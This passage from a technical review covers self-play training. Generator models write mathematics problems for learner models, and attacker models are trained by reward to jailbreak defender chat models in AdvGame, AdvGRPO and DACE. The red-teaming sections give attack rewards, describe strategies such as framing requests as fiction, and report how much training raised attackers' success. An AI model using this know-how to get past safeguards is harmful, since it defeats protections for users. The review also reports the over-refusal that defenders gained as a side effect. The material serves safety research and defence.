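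*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) combines failure selection with a reward for improvement, on the same kind of task as the 20-round study. A language model writes the examples. The system keeps an example if it fools the learner and three judge models all agree with its intended label, then clusters similar failures together. A selector then chooses which clusters to train on. Its reward is the learner's improvement on validation data after retraining, minus penalties for forgetting and for the amount of data used.

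With this method, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.0% on a test set that people had written to fool models, and from 88.5% to 92.6% on an ordinary one. These gains come from new data, strict label checks and the selector together, so they don't show how much the reward for improvement contributed. The reward also affects only how the system chooses among failures it has already found, since the model that writes the examples receives no reward.

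## Language models that write their own training problems

A developer can use reinforcement learning to change which training examples a language model writes. The reward then affects which examples exist, as well as which ones the learner trains on. Most of these experiments use mathematics, programming or search questions, and the generator and learner usually start as copies of the same model.

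### A generator rewarded for measured gain

Sundaram and colleagues built the most direct test of measured gain, a method they call SOAR. They wanted to improve a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on mathematics problems it couldn't solve. They took two collections of competition problems, MATH and HARP, and kept only the problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, which left 719 from MATH and 1,428 from HARP. They held back half of each for testing. Training directly on such problems achieves little, because a group of attempts that all fail gives no signal.

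The generator's input never includes the hard problems. In each step of its training, the generator writes several sets of 64 problems with answers. The reward for each set is the learner's measured improvement on 64 of the hard training problems, averaged over four copies of the learner that each train on the set for ten steps. A filter checks the format of the problems, but nothing checks whether a problem makes sense or its answer is right.

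The procedure normally discards the trained copies. But if the generator's average reward over its last three steps exceeds one percentage point, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new learner, and later sets have to improve on it.

No run replaced the learner more than four times. The problem sets that led to these replacements contained 128 to 256 problems in total. To test them, the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on these problems and the hard training problems together. For comparison, they trained other generators on the truncated failure reward, which is 1 − p, or zero if the learner never succeeds. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that each model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

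| Training data | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems and the promoted sets | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Hard problems and 128 new ones from generators trained on measured gain | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Hard problems and 128 new ones from generators trained on the truncated failure reward | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Hard problems and 128 ordinary problems from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 |

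The promoted sets improved on direct training by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP (before rounding). They also raised the score on OlympiadBench, a third collection that played no part in the reward, from 6.9% to 10.6% with the sets from MATH and to 12.0% with those from HARP. But success on a single attempt remained rare, rising from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH. The trained generators were no better than the original model at solving the hard MATH problems themselves, so writing useful practice problems seems to be a separate skill from solving hard ones.

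In the last row of the table, adding 128 ordinary MATH problems worked slightly better than the promoted sets on MATH and about as well on HARP, without training a generator. SOAR is therefore most useful when no suitable collection of easier problems is available.

### The cost of measuring the gain

Each SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or 1,536 to 1,920 GPU-hours. That is 6 to 15 GPU-hours for each problem in the promoted sets, although the trained generator can write more problems afterward. Much of the computation goes to the trial runs. With four sets per step and four copies per set, 200 steps require at least 3,200 short training runs.

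Sundaram and colleagues tested whether direct training would catch up with SOAR if given more computing power. Making four times as many attempts at each hard problem raised the MATH score from 9.6% to 12.4%, well short of SOAR's 18.9%. But an ordinary direct training run took only about 96 processor-hours, and even four times that is far less than SOAR used.

*GASP* (2026), another self-play paper, also notes that a reward for improvement can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. The promotion threshold of one percentage point, which is less than one extra correct answer out of 64, shows how small the measured effects were. Methods such as *CompassPlay* try to estimate the gain without trial runs.

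### Why measured gain preserved diversity

Training on the truncated failure reward reduced the variety of generated problems much more than training on measured gain did. Sundaram and colleagues calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection effectively contains, for samples of 128 problems. The untrained generator scored 34.91. Generators trained on measured gain scored 31.99 with MATH as the target and 34.66 with HARP, while those trained on the truncated failure reward scored 10.82.

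One of the three generators trained on the truncated failure reward also collapsed in a more damaging way. Learners trained on its problems made little or no progress on any of the three collections, while some of the other generators produced highly effective problems. The lower average for this reward is therefore partly due to one bad run, and the failure rate might be different in a larger experiment.

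One likely reason for the difference in variety is that SOAR rewards the learner's improvement from a whole set of problems. The truncated failure reward for a set was the average over its problems, so 64 copies of one high-scoring problem would earn as much as 64 different, equally high-scoring ones. Under measured gain, the copies would probably earn less, because the learner would have little left to learn after the first few. Measured gain can therefore favour variety without an explicit term for it.

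A less favourable explanation is that measured gain, as a noisy reward, changed the generator less and so preserved more of its original variety. The truncated failure reward rose smoothly during training, while measured gain went up and down. Measured gain still changed what the generator wrote, reducing the share of ambiguous problems from 42% to 21%. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare generators that differ from the original model by the same amount.

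SOAR was tested on only one model, with 3 billion parameters, and only on mathematics. The experiment also didn't train a generator on the plain failure reward or on the learnability score p(1 − p). The results show that rewarding measured gain can train a useful generator and can beat a close relative of the failure reward, but they don't show how well a failure reward would work if a filter removed the faulty problems.

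### Gates and the two routes to collapse

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the failure reward with and without a gate. A single model with 4 billion parameters was both generator and learner, with a different prompt for each role. As generator, it wrote a Python program and an input, and as learner, it predicted what the program would print. The generator's reward was 1 minus the learner's accuracy over eight attempts, even for problems the learner never solved. The gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs finished without an error and gave the same output.

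The team also varied how it determined the correct answer. To compute the generator's reward, it checked answers against either the program's real output or the output the generator claimed. It rewarded the learner either for predicting the real output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The table shows accuracy on held-out prediction problems, which started at about 0.14.

| Answer used for the generator's reward | Learner's reward | With gate | Without gate |
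|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 |
| Claimed output | Real output | not tested | 0.006 |

Every version learned with the gate and collapsed without it, in one of two ways. A learner rewarded for agreement gets the maximum reward when all its attempts give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Without the gate, this learner came to give consistent answers regardless of the program. Within about 200 steps, its attempts almost always agreed and its accuracy was close to zero.

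A learner rewarded for predicting the real output gains nothing by agreeing on a wrong answer. The learner still failed, because the generator began writing programs with no stable output, such as ones that depend on an ordering Python randomises each time it starts. No prediction is reliably right for these programs, so the learner's reward became noise. The programs resemble the ambiguous family C in the invented example.

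To confirm that these were separate mechanisms, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always return one whole number. Without the gate, learners rewarded for the real output no longer collapsed. They scored 0.50 and 0.58, near the starting level of 0.53, while gated versions reached about 0.6. Learners rewarded for agreement still fell, to 0.38 and 0.18. Unstable outputs were therefore necessary for collapse when learners were rewarded for the real output, but not when they were rewarded for agreement.

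Pu and colleagues argue that collapse in self-play depends more on what enters the training data than on the reward, which researchers often blame. The gate stabilised training under every reward they tried, and no reward stabilised Python training without it. When the learner was rewarded for agreement and there was no gate, basing the generator's reward on real outputs even made the collapse faster. Pu and colleagues think this generator wrote cleaner programs, on which the learner's attempts converged sooner.

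However, Pu and colleagues' conclusion is broader than their experiment supports, because both generator rewards they tested were failure rewards, not measured gain or the learnability score. SOAR had no check for valid problems, yet its generators did not collapse when trained on measured gain. But SOAR's promotion step works much like a gate. It discards almost every trained copy and keeps one only after a sustained improvement on real problems with known answers, so the effects of bad problem sets can't accumulate in the learner. Measured gain served as both a reward and a gate, so SOAR's stability is compatible with Pu and colleagues' argument.

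Using one model for both roles may also have made the collapse worse. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes practice tasks for a model learning to call software tools. Sharing parameters between the two roles cut average accuracy from 47.8% to 30.4%.

### Leaks in the gate

Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested gates that let through a random fraction of the programs they should have rejected. They used the version with claimed outputs and a reward for agreement. When the gate let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy on the held-out problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but on the training problems the gap between the learner's agreement and its accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44.

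With a leak of 40%, accuracy on the held-out problems was 0.004. A broader average that included other programming tests was still 0.33, slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. Starting with a strict gate and loosening it later did not help either. A run that switched to a 5% leak after 150 steps had an accuracy of 0.48 at step 500, compared with 0.69 under the strict gate.

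These figures probably overstate the danger for a learner trained on real outputs, because rewarding agreement makes errors easier to reinforce. But they show how a self-play system can amplify a gate's mistakes. Bad programs that enter training change both roles and so affect what the generator writes next.

The gate did not ensure a steady supply of new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's programs entered the training data, and learning stalled once the learner had exhausted the stored ones. Pu and colleagues attribute the stall to a shortage of new problems of suitable difficulty, and loosening the gate did not help.

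### Rewards for intermediate difficulty

Many self-play systems reward the generator most for problems within a chosen range of difficulty, rather than simply for making the model fail. Besides *Tool-R0*, three recent systems show how much this range varies.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) extends R-Zero, an earlier system that learns mathematics without human-written problems. Because the system has no answer key, it measures the share of the learner's attempts that give the most common answer. The generator's reward peaks when that share is 50%. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions with a search engine. Its generator gets the highest reward when exactly one attempt succeeds and no reward when all or none do. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) rewards the generator only when the success rate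 is between 50% and 90%, with the highest reward at 75%.

The table shows each formula's value for eight attempts, divided by that formula's maximum. It leaves out separate terms for variety and format. For Li and colleagues and for Mishra, "successes" are attempts that agree with the most common answer.

| Reward | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain failure reward | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
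| Zhang and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Mishra | 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues' formula is the truncated failure reward on a different scale. It favours problems on which seven of the eight attempts fail, which leaves a learner little to learn from. But their learner also trains with guidance. The generator records the searches it made while constructing each question, and a copy of the model with access to this record guides the learner through its attempt. The system beat an earlier one by 0.7 to 1.6 points on average over seven tests. Since both systems used the same difficulty reward, the improvement is evidence for the extra guidance rather than the shape of the reward.

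Acikgoz and colleagues tested the shape of the reward more directly. Their reward is flat between success rates of 25% and 75% and slopes down on either side. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 47.8% to 43.5%, and keeping the range but replacing the slopes with sudden cut-offs lowered it almost as much, to 44.1%. The slopes give a generator whose tasks are slightly too hard a higher reward for making them slightly easier, whereas cut-offs give it no such guidance until a task falls inside the range. The test used one small model, but it suggests that how the reward falls off matters as well as where it peaks.

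None of these experiments compared all the reward shapes in one system, so they don't identify a best level of difficulty. Li and colleagues' reward, like the learnability score, stays near its maximum on an ambiguous question that splits the learner's attempts evenly. Because the system has no answer key, the learner trains on the majority answer as if it were correct. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that majority voting can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong.

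### Variety that is only on the surface

Training a generator to aim for a certain difficulty does not stop its problems from becoming less varied, because it can write one kind of problem at that difficulty again and again. Mishra divided mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning and counted how many groups a generator's problems covered. The untrained model covered 89, but only 65 after training with R-Zero. The ten largest groups then held 80% of its questions, up from 61%. One group held 951 questions, almost all about when one polynomial is divisible by another.

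R-Zero already penalized repetition, but it compared only the wording of questions within the same batch. Li and colleagues found that this left two gaps. First, the generator could return to questions from earlier rounds. The share of questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even while the penalty fell, which suggested growing variety. Second, questions could tell different stories but use the same method. For example, working out the numbers of chickens and rabbits from their legs takes the same reasoning as working out the numbers of two kinds of vehicle from their wheels.

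*R-Diverse* therefore compares questions by how they are solved. Another model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, replacing details such as animals or vehicles with neutral variable names. The system turns these programs into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It penalises a new question for resembling other questions in its batch, its closest match from earlier rounds, or the earlier questions on average. It also uses replay, drawing 30% of the learner's training data from earlier rounds so that the learner keeps old skills as it trains on new topics.

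Over five rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 42.6% to 52.6% on average across seven mathematics tests. With R-Zero, it peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and then fell to 42.9%. Removing the whole memory of earlier questions lowered the score by 3.0 points, removing only replay lowered it by 1.4, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. Even with all the parts in place, GPT-4o classified 53% of the questions in the last round as repeats.

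*π-Play* has no reward for variety. It compares each question only with others that need the same number of search steps, so the generator can't raise its reward by switching to whichever number of steps scores best. But the reward doesn't discourage the generator from repeating one kind of question at each number of steps.

Mishra's reward favours neglected topics by multiplying the difficulty score by

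1 + 5 × exp(−n/m),

where n is the recent number of questions in the same group and m is the average over all groups. The multiplier is 6 for a group with no recent questions, about 2.8 for an average one, and close to 1 for a group with five times the average. Because the bonus multiplies the difficulty score, a question outside the permitted range earns nothing however rare it is. An added bonus would let the generator profit from strange but useless questions.

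With this reward, the generator reached 107 of the 128 groups, and the ten largest groups held 42% of its questions. On a test of 500 problems, the learner's accuracy rose from 79.6% with R-Zero to 80.5%, or about four more problems. It reached 81.0% when each new generator also started from the latest learner. Two of the four strengths Mishra tried for the bonus gave worse results than R-Zero. Mishra also acknowledges that the reward and the measurement of coverage used the same groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a generator can learn to spread its questions over known groups, but weak evidence that this improves the learner.

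Developers can also add variety through the prompt. Acikgoz and colleagues give their generator a randomly chosen subject, number of tools and number of steps for each task. Yu, Mou and colleagues found that 1,000 requests generated using a whole dataset as a source of examples had a Vendi score of 29.1, while those from the most varied model without examples scored 12.0. But in early tests of SOAR, a generator that saw sample questions often copied them.

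### Transfer to safety training

SOAR's most surprising result, and the hardest to apply to safety, is that its promoted problems helped the learner even though most lacked fully correct solutions. When Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the problems, it found a fully correct solution for only 32.8% of them. About 65% were well posed, meaning complete and solvable. Problems from the generators trained on the truncated failure reward had correct solutions 55.5% of the time but helped the learner less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a model that has stopped improving, a coherent and varied set of problems matters more than correct answers.

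This tolerance for wrong answers may depend on the subject. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, and a learner will rarely produce the one the generator supplied. The learner therefore often earns no reward on a mislabelled problem, which wastes the attempt but does little harm. The learners in SOAR's final tests also trained on real problems with correct answers, which could offset some of the mislabelled ones.

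In safety training, the judge often chooses between two labels, safe and unsafe, and the learner may produce both kinds of response. If the judge labels a harmful response as safe, training makes that response more likely. The opposite mistake teaches the learner to refuse harmless requests. A set of examples with two-thirds of its labels wrong would therefore train the learner in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

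*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) is a closer comparison. It studies clinical tasks, many of which have no single correct answer. A 27-billion-parameter model gained only 1.8 points from training on tasks it had generated itself, but 14.2 points after the system repaired the criteria for marking the answers. For documents such as referral letters, the original criteria had tended to reward the expected format, and the repaired ones rewarded the content. A safety judge could make the same mistake by rewarding a response for sounding cautious even though it contains harmful information.

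Written criteria can make judges more reliable. Yu, Mou and colleagues built 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge into choosing the worse response. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 36% of the time without written criteria and 75% with them. A judge that is wrong on a quarter of difficult cases would still be a poor filter. Running a program twice can show that its output is unstable, but there is no equally simple test for whether a request is harmful. Automated checks are more feasible when the failure is an action, such as an agent sending a file it should have kept private.

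The preference for intermediate difficulty also transfers badly from mathematics to attacks. In the invented example, Mishra's range of 50% to 90% would exclude every family the generator writes, including B, which training could largely fix. All four difficulty rewards, like the learnability score, would be zero for D, the rare and severe failure. A mathematics problem that the learner always fails can usually wait until the learner has mastered easier ones, but an attack that always works is urgent. A developer using these rewards would therefore need another way to get such attacks into training.

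## Training chat models against generators rewarded for failures

A generator rewarded for failures gets the maximum reward for an attack that always works, so it brings such attacks into training without needing an extra mechanism. This is a large advantage in safety work, and most research on training chat models against an attacking model has used some form of failure reward. Researchers have mainly added terms to keep the attacks realistic and varied.

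### From finding failures to training on them

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) established the approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by using reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. The reward was a toxicity classifier's score for the target's replies. Later researchers kept this kind of reward but changed how the generator varies its attacks.

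*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) adds a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning, so repeating a successful attack earns less. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a training method that aims to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of producing only the best one. If the reward were the plain failure rate, such a generator would draw 39% of its attacks in the invented example from family D, 37% from the ambiguous family C and 23% from family B, so the fixable and ambiguous families would both get a substantial share.

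OpenAI's method, from *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), gives the attacker many specific goals. The attacker makes several attempts and earns reward for successes that differ from its previous attempts. All three methods encourage variety among failures, but none accounts for whether the chatbot could learn from them.

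ReverseGen (2025) trains a proposer to write queries that a target model answers badly, then trains the target on data built from those queries. In tests on safety, honesty and mathematics with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this data worked better than human-annotated data or ordinary model-written data. The result supports looking for failures, but the comparison didn't include a generator rewarded for learning progress.

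### Three systems tested on the same learner

Other systems update the generator as the learner improves. Three of them use the same learner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In Self-RedTeam (2025), one model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. In such a game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish neither deflects a harmful request nor helps with a harmless one. Their system, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and rewards the attacker only when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A judge also checks that each attack keeps the meaning of the original request, and an attack that fails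 this check can't win.

AdvGRPO, the system built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, uses a graded score. A judge rates each response from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the harmful request, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The attacker's main reward is

attack reward = fit × (harm + detail) / 200.

A refusal has no fit, so it earns the attacker nothing. The attacker also receives a smaller reward for writing coherent attacks that stay on the assigned goal. Half of the defender's training uses harmless requests from a fixed dataset, so the attacker never searches for over-refusals, unlike the one in AdvGame.

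One objection to failure rewards is that GRPO gets no training signal when the learner always fails and the judge gives only pass or fail. AdvGRPO and AdvGame weaken this objection. AdvGRPO's judge can give different scores to two harmful answers, and AdvGame's judge picks the better of two answers, so even two failures can produce a training signal. The defender may therefore learn from attacks like those in family D before it has resisted any of them.

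The table shows the results in percent. The first four rows give attack success rates on collections of existing attacks, where lower is better. The next two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Original model, AdvGRPO's judges | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
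|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| Harmless requests, XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
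| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

The two papers used different judges, so each system should be compared with the original model as scored in the same paper. Bullwinkel and colleagues print the other systems' published results beside their own, which hides the difference in judges. The original model answers 95.6% of the harmless XSTest requests according to their judges, but only 82.4% according to those used by Paulus and colleagues.

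Relative to its own baseline, AdvGame cut successful attacks by 88% on WildJailbreak and 72% on DAN. AdvGRPO with the larger attacker cut them by 75% and 39%. Part of AdvGame's lead on WildJailbreak may come from its training data, which started from plain harmful requests in WildJailbreak, while AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from a different collection. General knowledge barely changed under any system.

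How much over-refusal increased depended on the attacker and the learner. With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO's defender resisted more attacks but left 11% of harmless WildJailbreak requests unanswered, up from under 1%. The increase was much larger when AdvGame trained another learner, Llama-3.1-8B, which went from answering 98.8% of harmless WildJailbreak requests to answering 69.9%, although its results on XSTest improved.

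Fixed collections of attacks can make a defender look stronger than it is, so Paulus and colleagues also ran three programs that search for attacks on the finished model. The two programs that write readable attacks succeeded on 45% and 49% of harmful requests against the original Qwen model, and on 7% and 10% against AdvGame's defender. The third program, which can produce unreadable text, still succeeded on 25% against the defender, down from 62% against the original model.

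### What the trained attacker contributes

These results come from whole systems, so they don't show how much the failure reward contributed. Paulus and colleagues came closest to isolating its effect by training an AdvGame attacker only to produce the right format, with no reward for successful attacks. The table compares this version with two other changes to the system.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
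|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker not rewarded for success | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of recent models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Rewarding the attacker for success halved the remaining attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The other two changes worsened results on every test by more than leaving the attacker untrained did. Scoring responses separately probably made the judge easier to exploit. The last row shows results without the running average of recent models that the system normally uses to generate training examples, which keeps training stable. A developer could therefore lose more by choosing a poor judge than by leaving the attacker untrained.

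Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the effect of starting with a weak attacker by skipping AdvGRPO's first stage, which trains the attacker alone. The average attack success rate against the final defender rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench, from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak and from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN. They explain that resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones, so the defender wins nearly every time and its rewards hardly vary. Each average covers only three runs, and the WildJailbreak results without the first stage varied so much (a standard deviation of 16.9 points) that the increase there could be chance. Still, the success rate rose on all four attack tests.

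The failure reward also teaches models to attack more effectively than willingness alone would allow. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested several attacker models that no longer had the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. One of these, based on Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 22.5% of requests in a single message. The same base model reached 79.1% after AdvGRPO's training. This strongly supports using the failure reward for auditing, where finding failures is the whole purpose.

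### Measured narrowing

As attackers become more successful, they may also become less varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* tracked attack success and variety over 24 attacker updates in each of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on harmless requests and on some of the successful attacks, paired with refusals.

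At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals that it had not trained on. A separate model turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The diversity measure is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks with the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before training.

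| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest diversity during training | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| After allowing for attack length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success on first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success on first attempt, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

In two runs, diversity rose well above its starting level after one or two updates, and in Run 1 it stayed above that level for eight updates. A developer who checked only early in training would have concluded that the failure reward made attacks more varied. Diversity later declined, partly because the attacks grew longer and embeddings of longer attacks tend to be closer together. Among attacks of similar length, diversity fell by about 30%, compared with nearly 40% when length was not controlled for.

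Quite different sets of attacks can have the same diversity value. Runs 1 and 3 ended with the same value, but a defender would have seen a much better mix of attacks in Run 3. Successful training attacks were sorted into seven broad strategies. By the last update of Run 1, 79% of the successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In Run 3, that strategy made up 32% of the successes, and three others made up between 17% and 30% each.

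The experiment used only one reward, so it can't show whether a reward for learning progress would have preserved more variety. It also had no version with a fixed defender. Training stopped early, partly for budget reasons, after the results had crossed the experiment's preset threshold for narrowing. This makes the statistical intervals look more certain than they are, although the decline appeared in all three runs.

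The defender's slow progress may have contributed to the narrowing, since a failure reward pushes the attacker away from a weakness only after the defender has overcome it. The attacker's typical success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first updates to about 40% in the last. The defender trained on at most 64 successful attacks per round, and familiar attacks kept earning rewards.

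Evidence from *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. The system trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. Tan and colleagues compared it with versions that trained only the attacker, and they also removed a penalty for attacks that resemble earlier ones. Their diversity score combines similarity in wording and meaning, and is higher for more varied attacks.

| Training | Diversity score | Success against a weak model | Success against a stronger model |
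|---|---|---|---|
| All three models, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| All three models, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker alone, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker alone, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Training all three models preserved far more variety than the penalty did, even though the penalty targets the same similarities that the score measures. The least varied attacker was the best against the weak model but almost useless against the stronger one, so a high attack success rate on one target can be a sign that the attacker has become less varied. Tan and colleagues report one run of each version. They also changed the judge's training along with the defender's, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

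Co-training doesn't always keep the attacker useful. Yu and colleagues tested attackers from MAGIC, which trains a separate attacker and defender in alternation, on four models not used in that training. The attacker's average success rate was 33% before training, 44% after 150 steps, and 14% after 300. By then it had lost most of its ability to attack even models with weaknesses that its own defender no longer had.

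### Varied words, same strategy

The usual remedy for a model whose outputs are becoming less varied is to increase its entropy, the unpredictability of each token (roughly, a word) it writes. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to do this in AdvGRPO. One added a reward for entropy in the first five tokens of an attack, where the attack's approach is set. The other rebalanced the training updates so that they wouldn't lower entropy overall.

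The entropy reward raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34, but the attack success rate fell from 84% to 73%. The attacks used a wider range of fictional and professional settings but relied on the same basic idea. A slightly larger reward made the attacker incoherent. Rebalancing the updates left both diversity and success almost unchanged.

An entropy bonus leads a generator to produce different kinds of example only if it measures variety among those kinds. A bonus for unpredictable words can reward a hundred rewordings of one strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, or giving the attacker instructions for different strategies. They also suspect that their defender remained weak on DAN because it had trained on a narrow range of attacks, which were unlike DAN's.

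### Coverage and replay in DACE

*DACE* rewards variety directly at the level of strategies, using its 120-cell grid of risk categories and attack styles. It also tries to prevent defender forgetting, in which earlier attacks begin to work again as the defender adapts to newer ones. Training proceeds as follows:

1. In a warm-up stage, the attacker learns from about 40,000 examples to choose a category and style, declare its choice, and rewrite a request accordingly.
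2. Each round of co-training starts with the defender fixed. The attacker writes four versions of each request, and a judge scores the defender's responses. The attacker then trains on a failure reward, a reward for using the correct format and a coverage reward.
3. The system stores successful attacks in an archive and counts how many fall in each cell of the grid.
4. The attacker then stays fixed while the defender trains on a mixture of 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive at each step.

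The coverage reward depends on how evenly the archive would be spread if it contained the new attack:

coverage reward = increase in the archive's entropy ÷ largest increase that any one attack could produce.

A negative result counts as zero, and the system halves the reward if the attack fails. Suppose a grid had four cells, holding 70, 20, 10 and 0 of the archive's attacks. A successful attack in the empty cell would earn a coverage reward of 1. One in the cell with 10 attacks would earn 0.30, one in the cell with 20 would earn 0.16, and one in the fullest cell would earn nothing. Without the division, the reward would shrink as the archive grew, because one attack hardly changes the entropy of a large archive.

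The archive also serves as the replay pool. For each attack, the system keeps a count s of tests in which the attack worked and a count f of tests in which the defender resisted. A new entry starts with s = 1 and f = 0. The estimated threat is

threat = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f),

so a new attack starts at 0.67. This is a Beta–Bernoulli model, which treats each test as a coin toss with an unknown probability and uses a Beta distribution to describe the uncertainty about that probability. To choose attacks for replay, the system draws one random value from each attack's distribution and takes the 32 attacks with the highest values. Attacks that often work usually come out on top, but one with few tests has a wide distribution and sometimes gets another chance.

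The defender answers each replayed attack four times, and the attack succeeds if any answer is unsafe. An attack that works on a quarter of attempts would succeed in 68% of replays. At the start of each round, the system multiplies its counts of successes and failures by 0.9, so that old results matter less as the defender changes. It removes an attack only when the estimated threat falls below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than two, so one lucky refusal can't remove it.

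Yu and colleagues tested the coverage reward and replay separately and together, with the same 7-billion-parameter learner. The last column shows how often attacks from around step 100 worked against the final defender.

| Version with the grid | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Cells reached by step 300 | Old attacks that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither coverage reward nor replay | 19.3% | not reported | not reported |
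| Replay only | 15.0% | 34.7% | 9.4% |
| Coverage reward only | 16.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% |
| Both | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% |

Replay alone lowered attack success by 4.3 points and the coverage reward alone by 3.3, but together they lowered it by 12.5. Replay alone repeated a narrow set of attacks, because without the coverage reward the archive contained attacks from only about a third of the grid. With the coverage reward alone, the attacker explored nearly the whole grid, but the defender lost much of what it had learned. Adding the grid to MAGIC without either mechanism lowered attack success by only half a point, so a list of strategies helps little unless the training method uses it. Each version had only one run.

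### How far DACE improves on MAGIC

In the main result, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 19.8% with MAGIC to 6.8% with *DACE*. Repeated training runs gave similar results. However, Qwen3Guard, which judged these attacks, also supplied the rewards during training. Yu and colleagues had two other judges score the same models.

| Judge | WildJailbreak, MAGIC | WildJailbreak, DACE | HarmBench, MAGIC | HarmBench, DACE |
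|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 19.8% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| WildGuard | 46.7% | 25.7% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.7% | 17.1% | 12.1% |

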